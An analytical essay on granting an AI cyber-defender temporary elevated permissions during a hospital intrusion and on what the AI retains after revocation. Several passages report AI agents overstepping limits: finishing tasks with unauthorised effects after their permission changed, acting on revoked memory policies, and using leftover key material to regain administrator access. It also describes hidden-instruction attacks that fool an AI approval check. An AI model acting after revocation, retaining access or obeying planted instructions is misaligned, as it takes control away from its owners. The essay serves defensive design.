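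*Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* describes a shutdown that appears complete because the cancellation succeeded, the original token no longer works and the local process has exited. But a worker on another machine can still act on a message from the agent that a queue had already accepted. The paper's protocol therefore returns "indeterminate", one of three possible results, when evidence is missing, however long the controller waits. The hospital should likewise treat copies that might be running on a supplier's computers as unaccounted for until the supplier confirms that they have stopped.

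If the AI may train models, the hospital should save the old weights first, because restoring them is much more reliable than unlearning. Even then, other systems may have used the altered model. Chen and colleagues consider restoring an earlier checkpoint only a local repair until tests also cover cached data, extra weights inherited by other models, and downstream agents. They advise isolating the altered version and recording what came from it before deleting anything, since deletion could destroy the evidence needed to find the rest.

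### Harm during the grant and gain after it

An AI that wrongly disconnected every machine on an intensive care ward could kill patients within minutes, but it would normally gain nothing it could use after its permissions were revoked. If it instead read the key that signs the hospital's administrator tokens, no alarm would sound and no patient would notice, but the AI could make itself an administrator a month later.

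If the head of security ranked the twelve grants by what the AI could still do after they were revoked, reading secrets, deploying code and changing access rules would be near the top. Reading logs would be somewhere in the middle, because it reveals the layout of the network but usually doesn't give access to anything. Isolating machines would be near the bottom, although it would be near the top of a ranking by the harm each grant could do within six hours. Deploying code and changing access rules would also be high in that ranking, while reading secrets and reading logs would be low.

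The rankings differ because harm during the grant depends mostly on what the AI changes, while lasting gain also depends on what it reads. Approval systems tend to check for changes. *L3M* (2026), a design for the software that runs an agent, rates each kind of action by whether the software can undo it and whether the agent's token limits its reach. Writing a file counts as "tame" because the software can undo it. Fetching a web page can't be undone, but it counts as tame because the token limits which sites the agent may visit. These ratings are sensible for judging what an action might damage, but by the same logic, reading a signing key from one approved server would count as tame too. *L3M* treats cloud credentials more cautiously. They aren't in its list of effects, so they count as irreversible and unlimited by default.

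The second ranking also depends on how well the hospital cleans up. Before any clean-up, the worst grants are those that provide working access, such as secrets, accounts and credentials. Once the hospital has replaced the signing key and its services reject tokens made with the old one, the copied key is useless. The hospital can't clean up after vulnerability searches and messages to outsiders without other people's help, though these may have looked less serious at hour six. A hospital that expects to be too busy to rotate anything for a week should therefore be most careful with secrets. One that has rehearsed its clean-up can grant access to secrets more freely, but should still be careful about what the AI learns about other organisations' weaknesses.

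### Keys the AI can use but not copy

The hospital can let the AI use a signing key without letting it read the key. *Hardware Keystores for AI Agent Signing Workflows* (Sambrook and Sovio, 2026) describes a system that keeps the key inside a hardware device. The agent sends a document to the device and gets back a signature. The key never enters the computer's ordinary memory, so neither the agent nor an intruder who takes it over can copy the key.

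The risk then moves to what the device signs. Text that the agent reads may contain hidden instructions, and the device can't distinguish requests caused by those instructions from the owner's. So Sambrook and Sovio added several checks before signing. If the owner knows in advance what the agent should sign, the owner registers the document's hash (a kind of checksum) before the agent reads anything from outside. The system then rejects any other document in less than a millisecond. If the owner hasn't registered anything, a person has to approve the request. The system also limits the number of signatures per session.

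In 144 test runs with three models that tended to follow hidden instructions, attacks succeeded 18.1% of the time without the checks and never with all of them. One check, a second AI that compared each request with the owner's instructions, was weak by itself. It approved a substitute document in all 60 trials where the file had a plausible name, such as one ending in "final_approved". The system was still safe because it didn't rely on that AI's approval.

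Requiring a person to approve each token would slow the hospital's response to an attack, because the hospital can't know in advance which tokens its scanning tools will need. As a compromise, the hospital could let the AI request up to 50 scanner tokens without approval, provided each expires by hour six. The expiry matters because a signature stays valid after the AI loses access to the device. The nurses' replacement credentials have to last beyond hour six, so a person should approve those.

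Most systems that use passwords require the password itself, so the hospital needs a broker that logs in to them for the AI. *Caging the Agents* (2026) describes one from a healthcare deployment, where an audit had found credentials scattered across configuration files. An intruder who takes over the agent can misuse the broker for a while, within limits on the rate, size and destination of requests, but never gets the credential. However, the hospital has to connect each system to the broker before the attack. If it never connected the old laboratory server, the AI either gets that server's password or can't log in.

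*Agent Authenticator* (2026) combines hardware-held keys, a separate key for each service, and a mandate signed by a person that limits what the agent may do with the keys. Separate keys reduce the clean-up, because a suspect key affects only one service, but they don't prevent misuse.

### Prepared accounts and disposable instances

An AI that can't create accounts or change its own permissions can't leave behind new identities that somebody has to find. Microsoft already blocks agents in its Entra login service from many high-privilege roles, and doesn't let administrators consent to those permissions for an agent. Twelve accounts prepared in advance would usually be enough for the hospital's scanning tools. The restriction causes the most trouble if the intruder has taken over the account system, because the prepared accounts may be compromised too, and a person then has to create new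 ones while the AI waits.

The hospital can use a disposable instance to read secrets and logs, give it no way to contact anyone outside, and delete it at hour six. This prevents the AI from remembering what it read, but also makes it a worse investigator, because it can't look up an unfamiliar program online or ask the supplier what the program does. If the intruder returns the next day, a new instance has to start again from the log, which could take hours unless staff have saved a summary of the findings that leaves out the secrets.

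Another option is to let the AI send data out without approval until it has read something sensitive, and require approval after that. Waghmare and Sufi tested such a rule on recorded runs of an older model. It would have stopped the harmful action for approval in all 29 attacks they could trace, compared with 18 for a rule based only on whether an action read or wrote data. Across 1,209 harmless runs, the stricter rule required 1,904 approvals, only nine more than the other. But it caught the 11 extra attacks only because it treated visiting a web page as a possible way to send data out. A defending AI would also read sensitive data almost immediately, so nearly every message it sent after that would need approval.

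Revoking the AI's tools promptly doesn't erase what it has already read. In *Lingering Authority* (2026), Santos-Grueiro built a system that gives a coding agent a temporary handle for each additional file it needs and cancels the handle when that part of the work is done. The system blocked all ten attempts to reuse a cancelled handle, while a comparison system without cancellation allowed all ten. Yet anything the agent had read could remain in its context. The hospital needs something like these handles to end the AI's access, and it also needs to run the AI in a disposable instance so that its memory is discarded when the work is done.

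### Planning the end of a grant

To undo a change, the hospital often needs information that the change destroys. *CoAgent* (2026) therefore divides each tool into three parts. The first saves what a reversal would need, the second makes the change, and the third can reverse it. For example, a tool that deletes a database first saves a copy of the data. Some actions, such as sending outside mail or making a payment, have no reversal step, and the system holds those back until earlier agents have finished.

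A snapshot of the hospital's whole network could take hours, which is too long during an attack. It would also include whatever the intruder had already changed, and copies of secrets that the AI must not be able to read. A list of accounts, access rules and scheduled jobs is much smaller. Staff could save one just before the grant and another at hour six, then compare them to find most of what needs review. Staff or the intruder would have made some of the changes, so the hospital would still need the logs to tell who made each one. Waghmare and Sufi require confirmation that a snapshot has worked before an agent may treat a change as restorable. This check matters in an emergency, when a full disk or a broken backup might otherwise go unnoticed.

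The hospital can also make its services check permission at the moment an action takes effect. Agents often prepare a request while they have approval and send it after the approval has ended. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects*, tested whether five models would stop by themselves. When nobody told them their permission had changed, all five usually finished their tasks with unauthorised effects, even where they could have looked up the change. A timely notice prevented nearly all of these effects for GPT, Fable and Sonnet models, but fewer for Qwen and Gemma. Services that checked permission when the action took effect blocked unauthorised effects whatever the model did. The check added less than a millisecond on average to an operation of about 50 milliseconds. It doesn't cover information that the agent has already disclosed.

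Finally, the hospital can schedule the rotation of secrets when it grants access, so that no one has to remember to do it later. At hour six, the system would withdraw the AI's access and then replace every secret the AI could have read, or only those it did read if the log is reliable. But the hospital also has to give each new password to the programs that used the old one, and any program it misses will stop working. If replacing a password might disconnect an infusion pump, the change should wait for a technician, and the hospital should treat the password as exposed until then.

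The schedule also shows in advance how much work the grant will create. If the AI can read 40 secrets, the hospital has to replace up to 40, and if the AI can read all 3,000, replacing them may take weeks. If the hospital can't replace a secret because it is built into an old device, it is safest to leave that secret out of the grant. The AI then can't defend the device directly, so staff have to do it by hand.

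### What current guidance covers

Microsoft's July guidance covers the beginning and end of an agent's access quite thoroughly. It recommends a minimal everyday role, with wider permissions only when a task requires them and an automatic return to that role afterwards. It warns that temporary access without an expiry mechanism becomes permanent in practice. It also recommends separate roles for reading and writing, additional approval for exports and changes to privileges, and a shutdown mechanism that actually invalidates tokens. It advises organisations to practise disabling an agent, rotating credentials and reversing the agent's actions, just as they test other features.

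The advice contains no step for finding out what an agent learned during its wider access, or which accounts it created. An organisation that follows the advice would have some of the necessary evidence, because the recommended logs record every resource the agent accessed and what it did there. The organisation would still have to work out that a resource called "pharmacy password" needs changing after the agent returns to its everyday role.

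The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written with agencies in the US, Canada, New Zealand and the UK, recommends limiting derived access. It would prohibit agents from changing their own privileges, and from delegating without approval unless there is an expiry time and a record of the chain of grants. It also recommends running agents where they can't write to logs, and requiring a person to approve any request to delete logs. To illustrate the risk, it describes an agent that installs security updates and is asked in one message to apply a patch and "clean up the firewall logs". The agent does both because its permissions allow it.

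The agencies want elevated rights revoked as soon as a task is finished, and they ask organisations to classify actions by impact, likelihood and reversibility. These criteria don't cover what an agent keeps, so reading a signing key could again score well. The agencies also don't include a step for clearing retained information. Their general advice is to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks, which rules out most of what the hospital's AI does in an emergency. In its July statement, the Australian agency said agents could become a "powerful force multiplier for cyber defenders", but it still recommended starting with lower-risk uses.

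*Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) distinguishes revocation from de-provisioning, the permanent removal of an agent's identity and everything attached to it. A revoked identity may keep its registrations and its trusted relationships with other systems. The hospital can't remove its AI's identity, because the AI goes back to its normal job at hour six. But it could give the AI a second identity for the emergency and remove that one afterward. Everything created during the attack would then be listed under one name, and a supplier that had come to trust that name would find that it no longer exists. Microsoft advises against creating a new identity for every task and prefers time limits on permissions. That is probably right for everyday work, but a hospital might need an emergency identity only once or twice a year.

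Research has a similar gap. In the work they surveyed, Ding and colleagues found mechanisms for granting and checking an agent's permissions, but almost none for revoking them dynamically or letting them expire over time.

### When the grant relaxes refusals

Relaxed refusals differ from the other grants because much of the gain goes to the person using the AI. Suppose the AI's provider switches off its filters for six hours, and an engineer asks the AI to write code that takes over the old X-ray controller, to find out whether the intruder could have done it. The engineer still has the code when the filters come back. It would work on the same kind of controller in any other hospital, and the hospital couldn't stop it by changing a password.

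The AI may also have saved a copy of the code in its notes, where a later instance could find a working attack that it would refuse to write. Resetting the AI and searching its notes for the code to delete it would remove that copy, but the engineer would still have one.

What the AI produces under a grant matters more than how many hours the grant lasts. An analysis of the intruder's log mostly concerns one attack and becomes less useful as the hospital repairs its network. A rule for detecting the intruder's malware helps other defenders, so the hospital may want to share it. The hospital should control working attack code most closely. It could have the AI write and run such code only on an isolated copy of the controller, and give staff the result but not the code. The drawback is that the supplier may want to see the attack work before it pays for a repair.

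The provider could also relax its filters for analysis but keep them for writing attacks. The two are hard to separate, because a precise explanation of how a piece of malware works includes much of what someone would need to rebuild it. If the hospital runs an open-weight model on its own machines, no provider sets that limit, so the hospital would have to decide beforehand which engineers may ask for attack code and where they must store it.

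## Should a temporary grant be judged as a permanent one?

A head of security who has to decide within minutes will probably treat a six-hour grant as a six-hour risk. The argument against this has four premises:

1. A grant that is useful for defence gives the AI more than the permission itself, such as information, accounts or people's trust.
2. Some of this survives when the owner revokes the permission.
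3. Nobody can be sure of finding and removing all of it.
4. What remains could make the AI, a successor or a thief more dangerous.

The conclusion is that an owner should approve a temporary grant only if the part that lasts would be acceptable for good.

This is less strict than it sounds, because the hospital needn't be willing to let the AI hold all five permissions forever. No hospital would let an AI disconnect machines whenever it liked, but the isolation permission could easily pass because it leaves so little behind. A permission to read one signing key for a minute could fail if the hospital had no way to replace the key.

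### Defending without acquiring anything

The hospital may be able to arrange the defence so that the AI acquires almost nothing. With a broker, a signing device and accounts prepared in advance, the AI can use secrets and accounts without keeping them.

These arrangements do less to limit what the AI learns, because it can't trace an intruder without learning how the network fits together and where it is weak. They also have to be in place before the attack, and they may not cover some old servers. A useful grant therefore gives the AI something beyond the temporary permissions, but the owner can largely control how much. With good preparation, it may be little more than a map of the network that slowly goes out of date.

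### Discarding the AI

*Revisable by Design* (2026), a theory of how agents can change course mid-task, divides an agent's state into what it knows and believes and what it has changed in the world. In this theory, the knowledge is the easy part, because it is data and "can always be truncated". On this view, the hospital can delete the AI's knowledge at hour six and only has to worry about what the AI changed on the network.

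That is right as long as the knowledge stays inside the instance and the weights don't change. Once the AI puts that knowledge in a note or message, it has changed something outside the instance. *L3M* has a separate category for such actions, where the software can restore the agent's own state but outsiders may already have seen the effect.

Marking a stored note as out of date may not help either. In *Revoked but Still Authoritative*, Shen, Toyoda and Leung (2026) tested five systems that store memories for AI agents. They gave each system a revoked policy and its replacement, then observed agents in nine scenarios with nine models. None of the systems enforced the revocation by default. The revoked policy ranked above its replacement in the search results, and agents acted on it. If the hospital's AI has saved a note that it may order machines disconnected, a new instance could read the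 note next month and tell a technician that it has this authority. Shen and colleagues also built a guard between the agent and its memory that withholds revoked records, but the hospital would have to install it.

An isolated instance of the AI that only reads logs and lists accounts leaves almost nothing behind. But it can't disconnect a machine or warn a supplier, so a hospital that needs those things done quickly has to accept that some of what the AI gains will outlast the temporary grant.

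### How sure does the hospital have to be?

In other areas of security, organizations don't require certainty that someone's access has ended. Hospitals let administrators resign without proof that they kept no passwords, and companies go back to work after a break-in without proof that they found every hidden account. By the same standard, good logs and a rebuild from clean images should be enough for an AI's owner.

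That depends on how much harm an overlooked item could cause. Chen and colleagues describe the unit of recovery as the set of "discovered" descendants, meaning the copies, summaries and rules that somebody has traced back to the original record. A repair reaches only those. In the invented example of the unlisted account, two good searches reduced the chance that an unlisted account remained from 20% to about 0.25%. If the account could cause a loss of 500, the expected loss is 1.25, which most owners would accept, but it rises to 250 if the account could cause a loss of 100,000.

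Nobody can be sure, but that alone is no reason to refuse a grant. The hospital has to estimate the probability of a loss and multiply it by the loss's size. The estimate will be least reliable where records are poor, which is a reason to be strict about grants that let an AI change its own logs.

### When the defender is trustworthy

If the hospital has good reason to trust its AI, what the AI learned during the attack looks like an advantage. The AI knows the network better, so it will respond faster next time. A hospital that wiped the AI's memory would have to teach it the same lessons again.

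This is a fair point about experience, but the AI that made a gain may not be the one that uses it. The provider may replace the model next year with one the hospital has less reason to trust, and the new model may inherit the notes, the accounts and the suppliers' goodwill. In July 2026, agents running on a different model used key material left on OpenAI's server to regain administrator access to it. A thief who takes over the hospital's AI, or hides instructions in a file it reads, also gets whatever the AI kept. Even the original AI may not deserve the hospital's trust, since good behaviour with narrow permissions is only limited evidence of how it would behave with wide ones.

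The knowledge can help both defenders and attackers. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), tools that detect software vulnerabilities may also help malicious actors find ways to attack, and it is unclear whether a given defensive development will bring a net security benefit.

Most of the useful things an AI gains from temporary access don't depend on the dangerous ones. Knowing how an intruder moved between machines can help it respond faster next time, even if last year's pharmacy password no longer works. If the AI is trustworthy, that is a good reason to let it keep its findings, but any leftover access should still be removed.

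### Refusing can be permanent too

An intruder can also make lasting gains by copying patient records, learning passwords and creating hidden accounts. All four premises apply more strongly to the intruder than to the AI, because a criminal would clearly misuse what it kept. If the hospital refuses the grant and the intruder copies the records, no later decision will get them back. An owner who considers only whether the AI could acceptably keep its gains permanently is ignoring what an intruder could keep if the grant is refused.

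Commey (2026) argues in *Who Does Withholding Delay?* that withholding an AI model delays only the people who can't get something similar elsewhere. If sophisticated attackers find substitutes faster than ordinary defenders do, withholding can delay the defenders more. Release isn't always better in his model, because casual misuse and irreversible losses can make withholding the better choice. The parallel with a live attack is imperfect, but the hospital's case is clearer in one respect, because refusing the grant holds back the AI and does nothing to the intruder, who never needed the hospital's approval.

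Delay matters as well as refusal. Commey calculates the chance that selected defenders put protection in place before attackers catch up and before a fixed period of exclusive access ends. The same formula can describe a race inside the hospital:

$$P=\frac{\mu}{\mu+\lambda}\left(1-e^{-(\mu+\lambda)\tau}\right)$$

Here *μ* is the rate at which the AI contains attacks, *λ* is the rate at which intruders achieve their goal, and *τ* is the length of the grant. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the AI needs ten minutes on average and the intruder fifteen, so that *μ* is 6 per hour and *λ* is 4. To the nearest percent, the AI then succeeds 60% of the time with either a one-hour or a six-hour grant. But if it has to wait fifteen minutes for approval, it succeeds only about 22% of the time, because the intruder has often finished by then.

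The formula crudely assumes that each side is equally likely to finish at any moment. It still suggests that the hospital should focus on approving grants quickly and could often make them shorter, which also gives the AI less time to acquire things. For AI providers, Commey suggests an emergency mode with authorisation tied to one case, an isolated workspace, logs that reveal tampering, and a review afterwards. A hospital could prepare its permissions with the same safeguards.

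### Byrnes and Christiano

The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes considered a much larger version of this problem in *What does it take to defend the world against out-of-control AGIs?* (2022). An AGI, or artificial general intelligence, would be able to do most of the intellectual work that people do. Byrnes asks whether careful people with AGIs under their control could protect everyone from an AGI that somebody else has lost control of. He is pessimistic, because destroying things is often easier than protecting them, and an AGI that doesn't need people to survive has more ways to attack. Careful people would also tend to keep their own AGIs within the law and under close supervision, limits that an out-of-control AGI would ignore.

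Paul Christiano's *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019) starts from a more hopeful idea. Suppose people with aligned AIs, which do what those people want, control 99% of the world's resources, and unaligned AIs control 1%. The people might be able to copy any strategy the unaligned AIs could use to gain influence, and gain influence in proportion to their larger share. The name comes from game theory, where a player in a symmetrical game can sometimes use the opponent's winning strategy. The influence has to be flexible, meaning that people can get it now and decide later how to use it. Christiano discusses eleven ways the assumption could fail but still finds it a useful starting point.

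Both pieces concern the long-run future of the world, whereas a hospital that loses its network can usually recover. But they help to explain why the decision is hard. Refusing permissions can make strategy-stealing fail, because the defender then can't do what the attacker does. But a password or a hidden account is a small piece of flexible influence, and if the defending AI turns out to be unaligned, each lasting gain moves some influence from the 99% to the 1%. The assumption therefore supports giving a defender what it needs during an attack and, equally, taking everything back afterwards.

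Later writers disagree about which side has the advantage. *AI offense defense balance in a multipolar world* (2025) agrees with Byrnes that the law binds the defender and not the attacker. A private security AI, for example, may have few legal options outside its client's own servers. But a defender may also have advantages an attacker lacks, such as public credibility and help from the authorities. The post considers looser rules for defensive AI but warns that these could themselves pose threats, the same problem as in the hospital case but on a national scale. It concludes that the balance is uncertain.

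Maschmeyer (2026), in *Deception and Detection*, argues that AI helps cyber defence more than attack, because attacks require creative deception, which AI models struggle with, whereas much of defence is pattern recognition, which they do well. The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, in which AI agents got in without a person directing them, makes his claim about attacks harder to accept. His claim about defence should reassure cautious owners. If a defending AI is most useful when it looks for patterns, much of its value comes from reading logs, and an AI that has read logs usually keeps less after its permissions are revoked than one that has read secrets or created accounts.

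*Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026) provides some direct evidence about defenders who get better AI. It studies Project Glasswing, through which Anthropic gave a group of large US firms early access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding software flaws. These firms more than doubled the number of flaws they disclosed, compared with Chinese and Russian firms that couldn't get the model, and they fixed flaws as quickly as before. Before the project, attackers exploited 1.4% of the firms' disclosed flaws within a month. That share fell by 0.9 percentage points relative to Chinese firms.

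However, the number of exploited flaws did not change, so much of the fall in the share may reflect the larger total. The study is good evidence that the extra disclosures didn't help attackers and weaker evidence that they prevented attacks. Mosk also can't tell whether customers installed the repairs. And the firms got a better model for searching code, which is different from giving an AI wide permissions during an attack. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre, quoted in *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026), says defenders have to adopt AI at least as fast as their adversaries. Nobody seems to have measured how much of the benefit of defenders adopting AI requires elevated permissions.

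### The value of keeping options open

In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, the economists Arrow and Fisher (1974) considered whether to develop a piece of wild land. A planner who builds now loses the wilderness permanently, but one who waits can still build after learning that the land is worth little as wilderness. A planner who compares only the average value of each choice overlooks this difference. Preserving the land has an extra value, called quasi-option value, because it lets the planner use information that arrives later. This is true even if the planner is not averse to risk.

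In its discussion of cost-benefit analysis, the OECD lists three conditions for this value: the outcome must be uncertain, the decision must be irreversible, and there must be a chance to learn more. It also notes that benefits can be as irreversible as costs. In the hospital, both choices may close off options, because both the AI's gains and the intruder's may last.

Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, points out another assumption in Arrow and Fisher's case, that information arrives with time whether or not anybody builds. By waiting during an attack, the hospital may learn more about the intruder, but it learns nothing about what the AI would keep. It can learn that only by making a grant, and the least risky way to make one is in a rehearsal on a copy of the network, before any intruder arrives.

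### A worked case

All the numbers in this case are invented. Without a grant, the hospital has a 30% chance of losing 100 in the attack. With one, the chance is 10%, so the grant is worth

$$(0.30-0.10)\times 100=20$$

The grant also leaves a 2% chance of a later loss of 500, perhaps because somebody uses a forgotten key to enter every hospital in the group. That costs

$$0.02\times 500=10$$

The hospital's expected gain is 10, so it should make the grant. An owner who refused because the lasting part was unacceptable on its own would give up that gain. But the grant stops being worthwhile if the lasting risk is above 4%, and nobody can reliably tell 2% from 5%. A hospital that couldn't survive a loss of 500 might also reasonably want a larger expected gain before taking the chance.

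It also matters who bears the loss. Suppose the lasting risk is really 5%, but 400 of the 500 would fall on other hospitals. The total expected loss is 25, so the grant does more harm than good, but the hospital making the decision sees a loss of only 5 and a gain of 15. This mismatch is most likely with vulnerabilities in widely used software, where the AI's knowledge threatens every customer of the supplier.

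Suppose instead that one grant in five leaves a 10% chance of the later loss and the rest leave none, so the average is still 2%. The hospital can use a test to find out which kind it is about to make. If it tests first and refuses the dangerous kind, it expects to gain 0.8 × 20, or 16, compared with 10 if it doesn't test. The option to refuse is therefore worth 6.

During an attack, testing takes time. If the delay halves the benefit of the grant from 20 to 10, testing first is worth 0.8 × 10, or 8, while granting at once is worth 10. The hospital should wait only if at least 12.5 of the original 20 would remain after the delay. If it rehearses before an attack, it can avoid the delay and still gain the extra 6 from testing.

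### Repeated grants

So far the calculation has counted the later loss once. Suppose instead that the 2% is the risk for a single year, and that it recurs every year until somebody removes what the AI kept. Suppose also that the hospital suffers one attack a year and makes the same grant each time. The table adds the chances together, which is close enough for numbers this small.

| Year | Lasting risk, nothing cleared | Gain or loss that year | Running total | Running total if cleared every year |
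|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | +10 | 10 | 10 |
| 2 | 4% | 0 | 10 | 20 |
| 3 | 6% | −10 | 0 | 30 |
| 4 | 8% | −20 | −20 | 40 |
| 5 | 10% | −30 | −50 | 50 |

Each grant has the same benefit, but without a clean-up the hospital also bears the risk from the leftovers of all the earlier ones. The first grant does the most damage because its leftovers last longest. Its benefit is 20 and its risk is 10 a year, so it has a net value of 10 if only one year of risk is counted. But it causes five years of risk, which total 50 and turn that gain into a net loss of 30. The total harm could be greater because leftovers can combine. For example, the AI might learn a password under one grant and gain a route to the login page under a later one.

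If the hospital clears everything before the next grant, it gains 10 every year. Even if each clean-up reduces that gain by 3, the hospital is 35 ahead after five years. An owner can therefore judge a temporary grant as temporary when somebody has scheduled the clean-up and has reason to think it works. Otherwise, the owner should count the lasting part as permanent, however short the grant was.

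Most real clean-ups will fall between the two. Suppose the hospital can remove three quarters of the risk that each grant leaves, and the remaining quarter is permanent because it comes from patients' diagnoses or from copies on other people's computers. The yearly risk over the first five years is then 2%, 2.5%, 3%, 3.5% and 4%. A grant only breaks even in the fifth year and brings a loss in every year after that. A hospital that expects regular attacks should therefore decide before the first grant whether it could accept the permanent risk from ten grants at once, and exclude from the grant anything that would leave more risk than it could accept.
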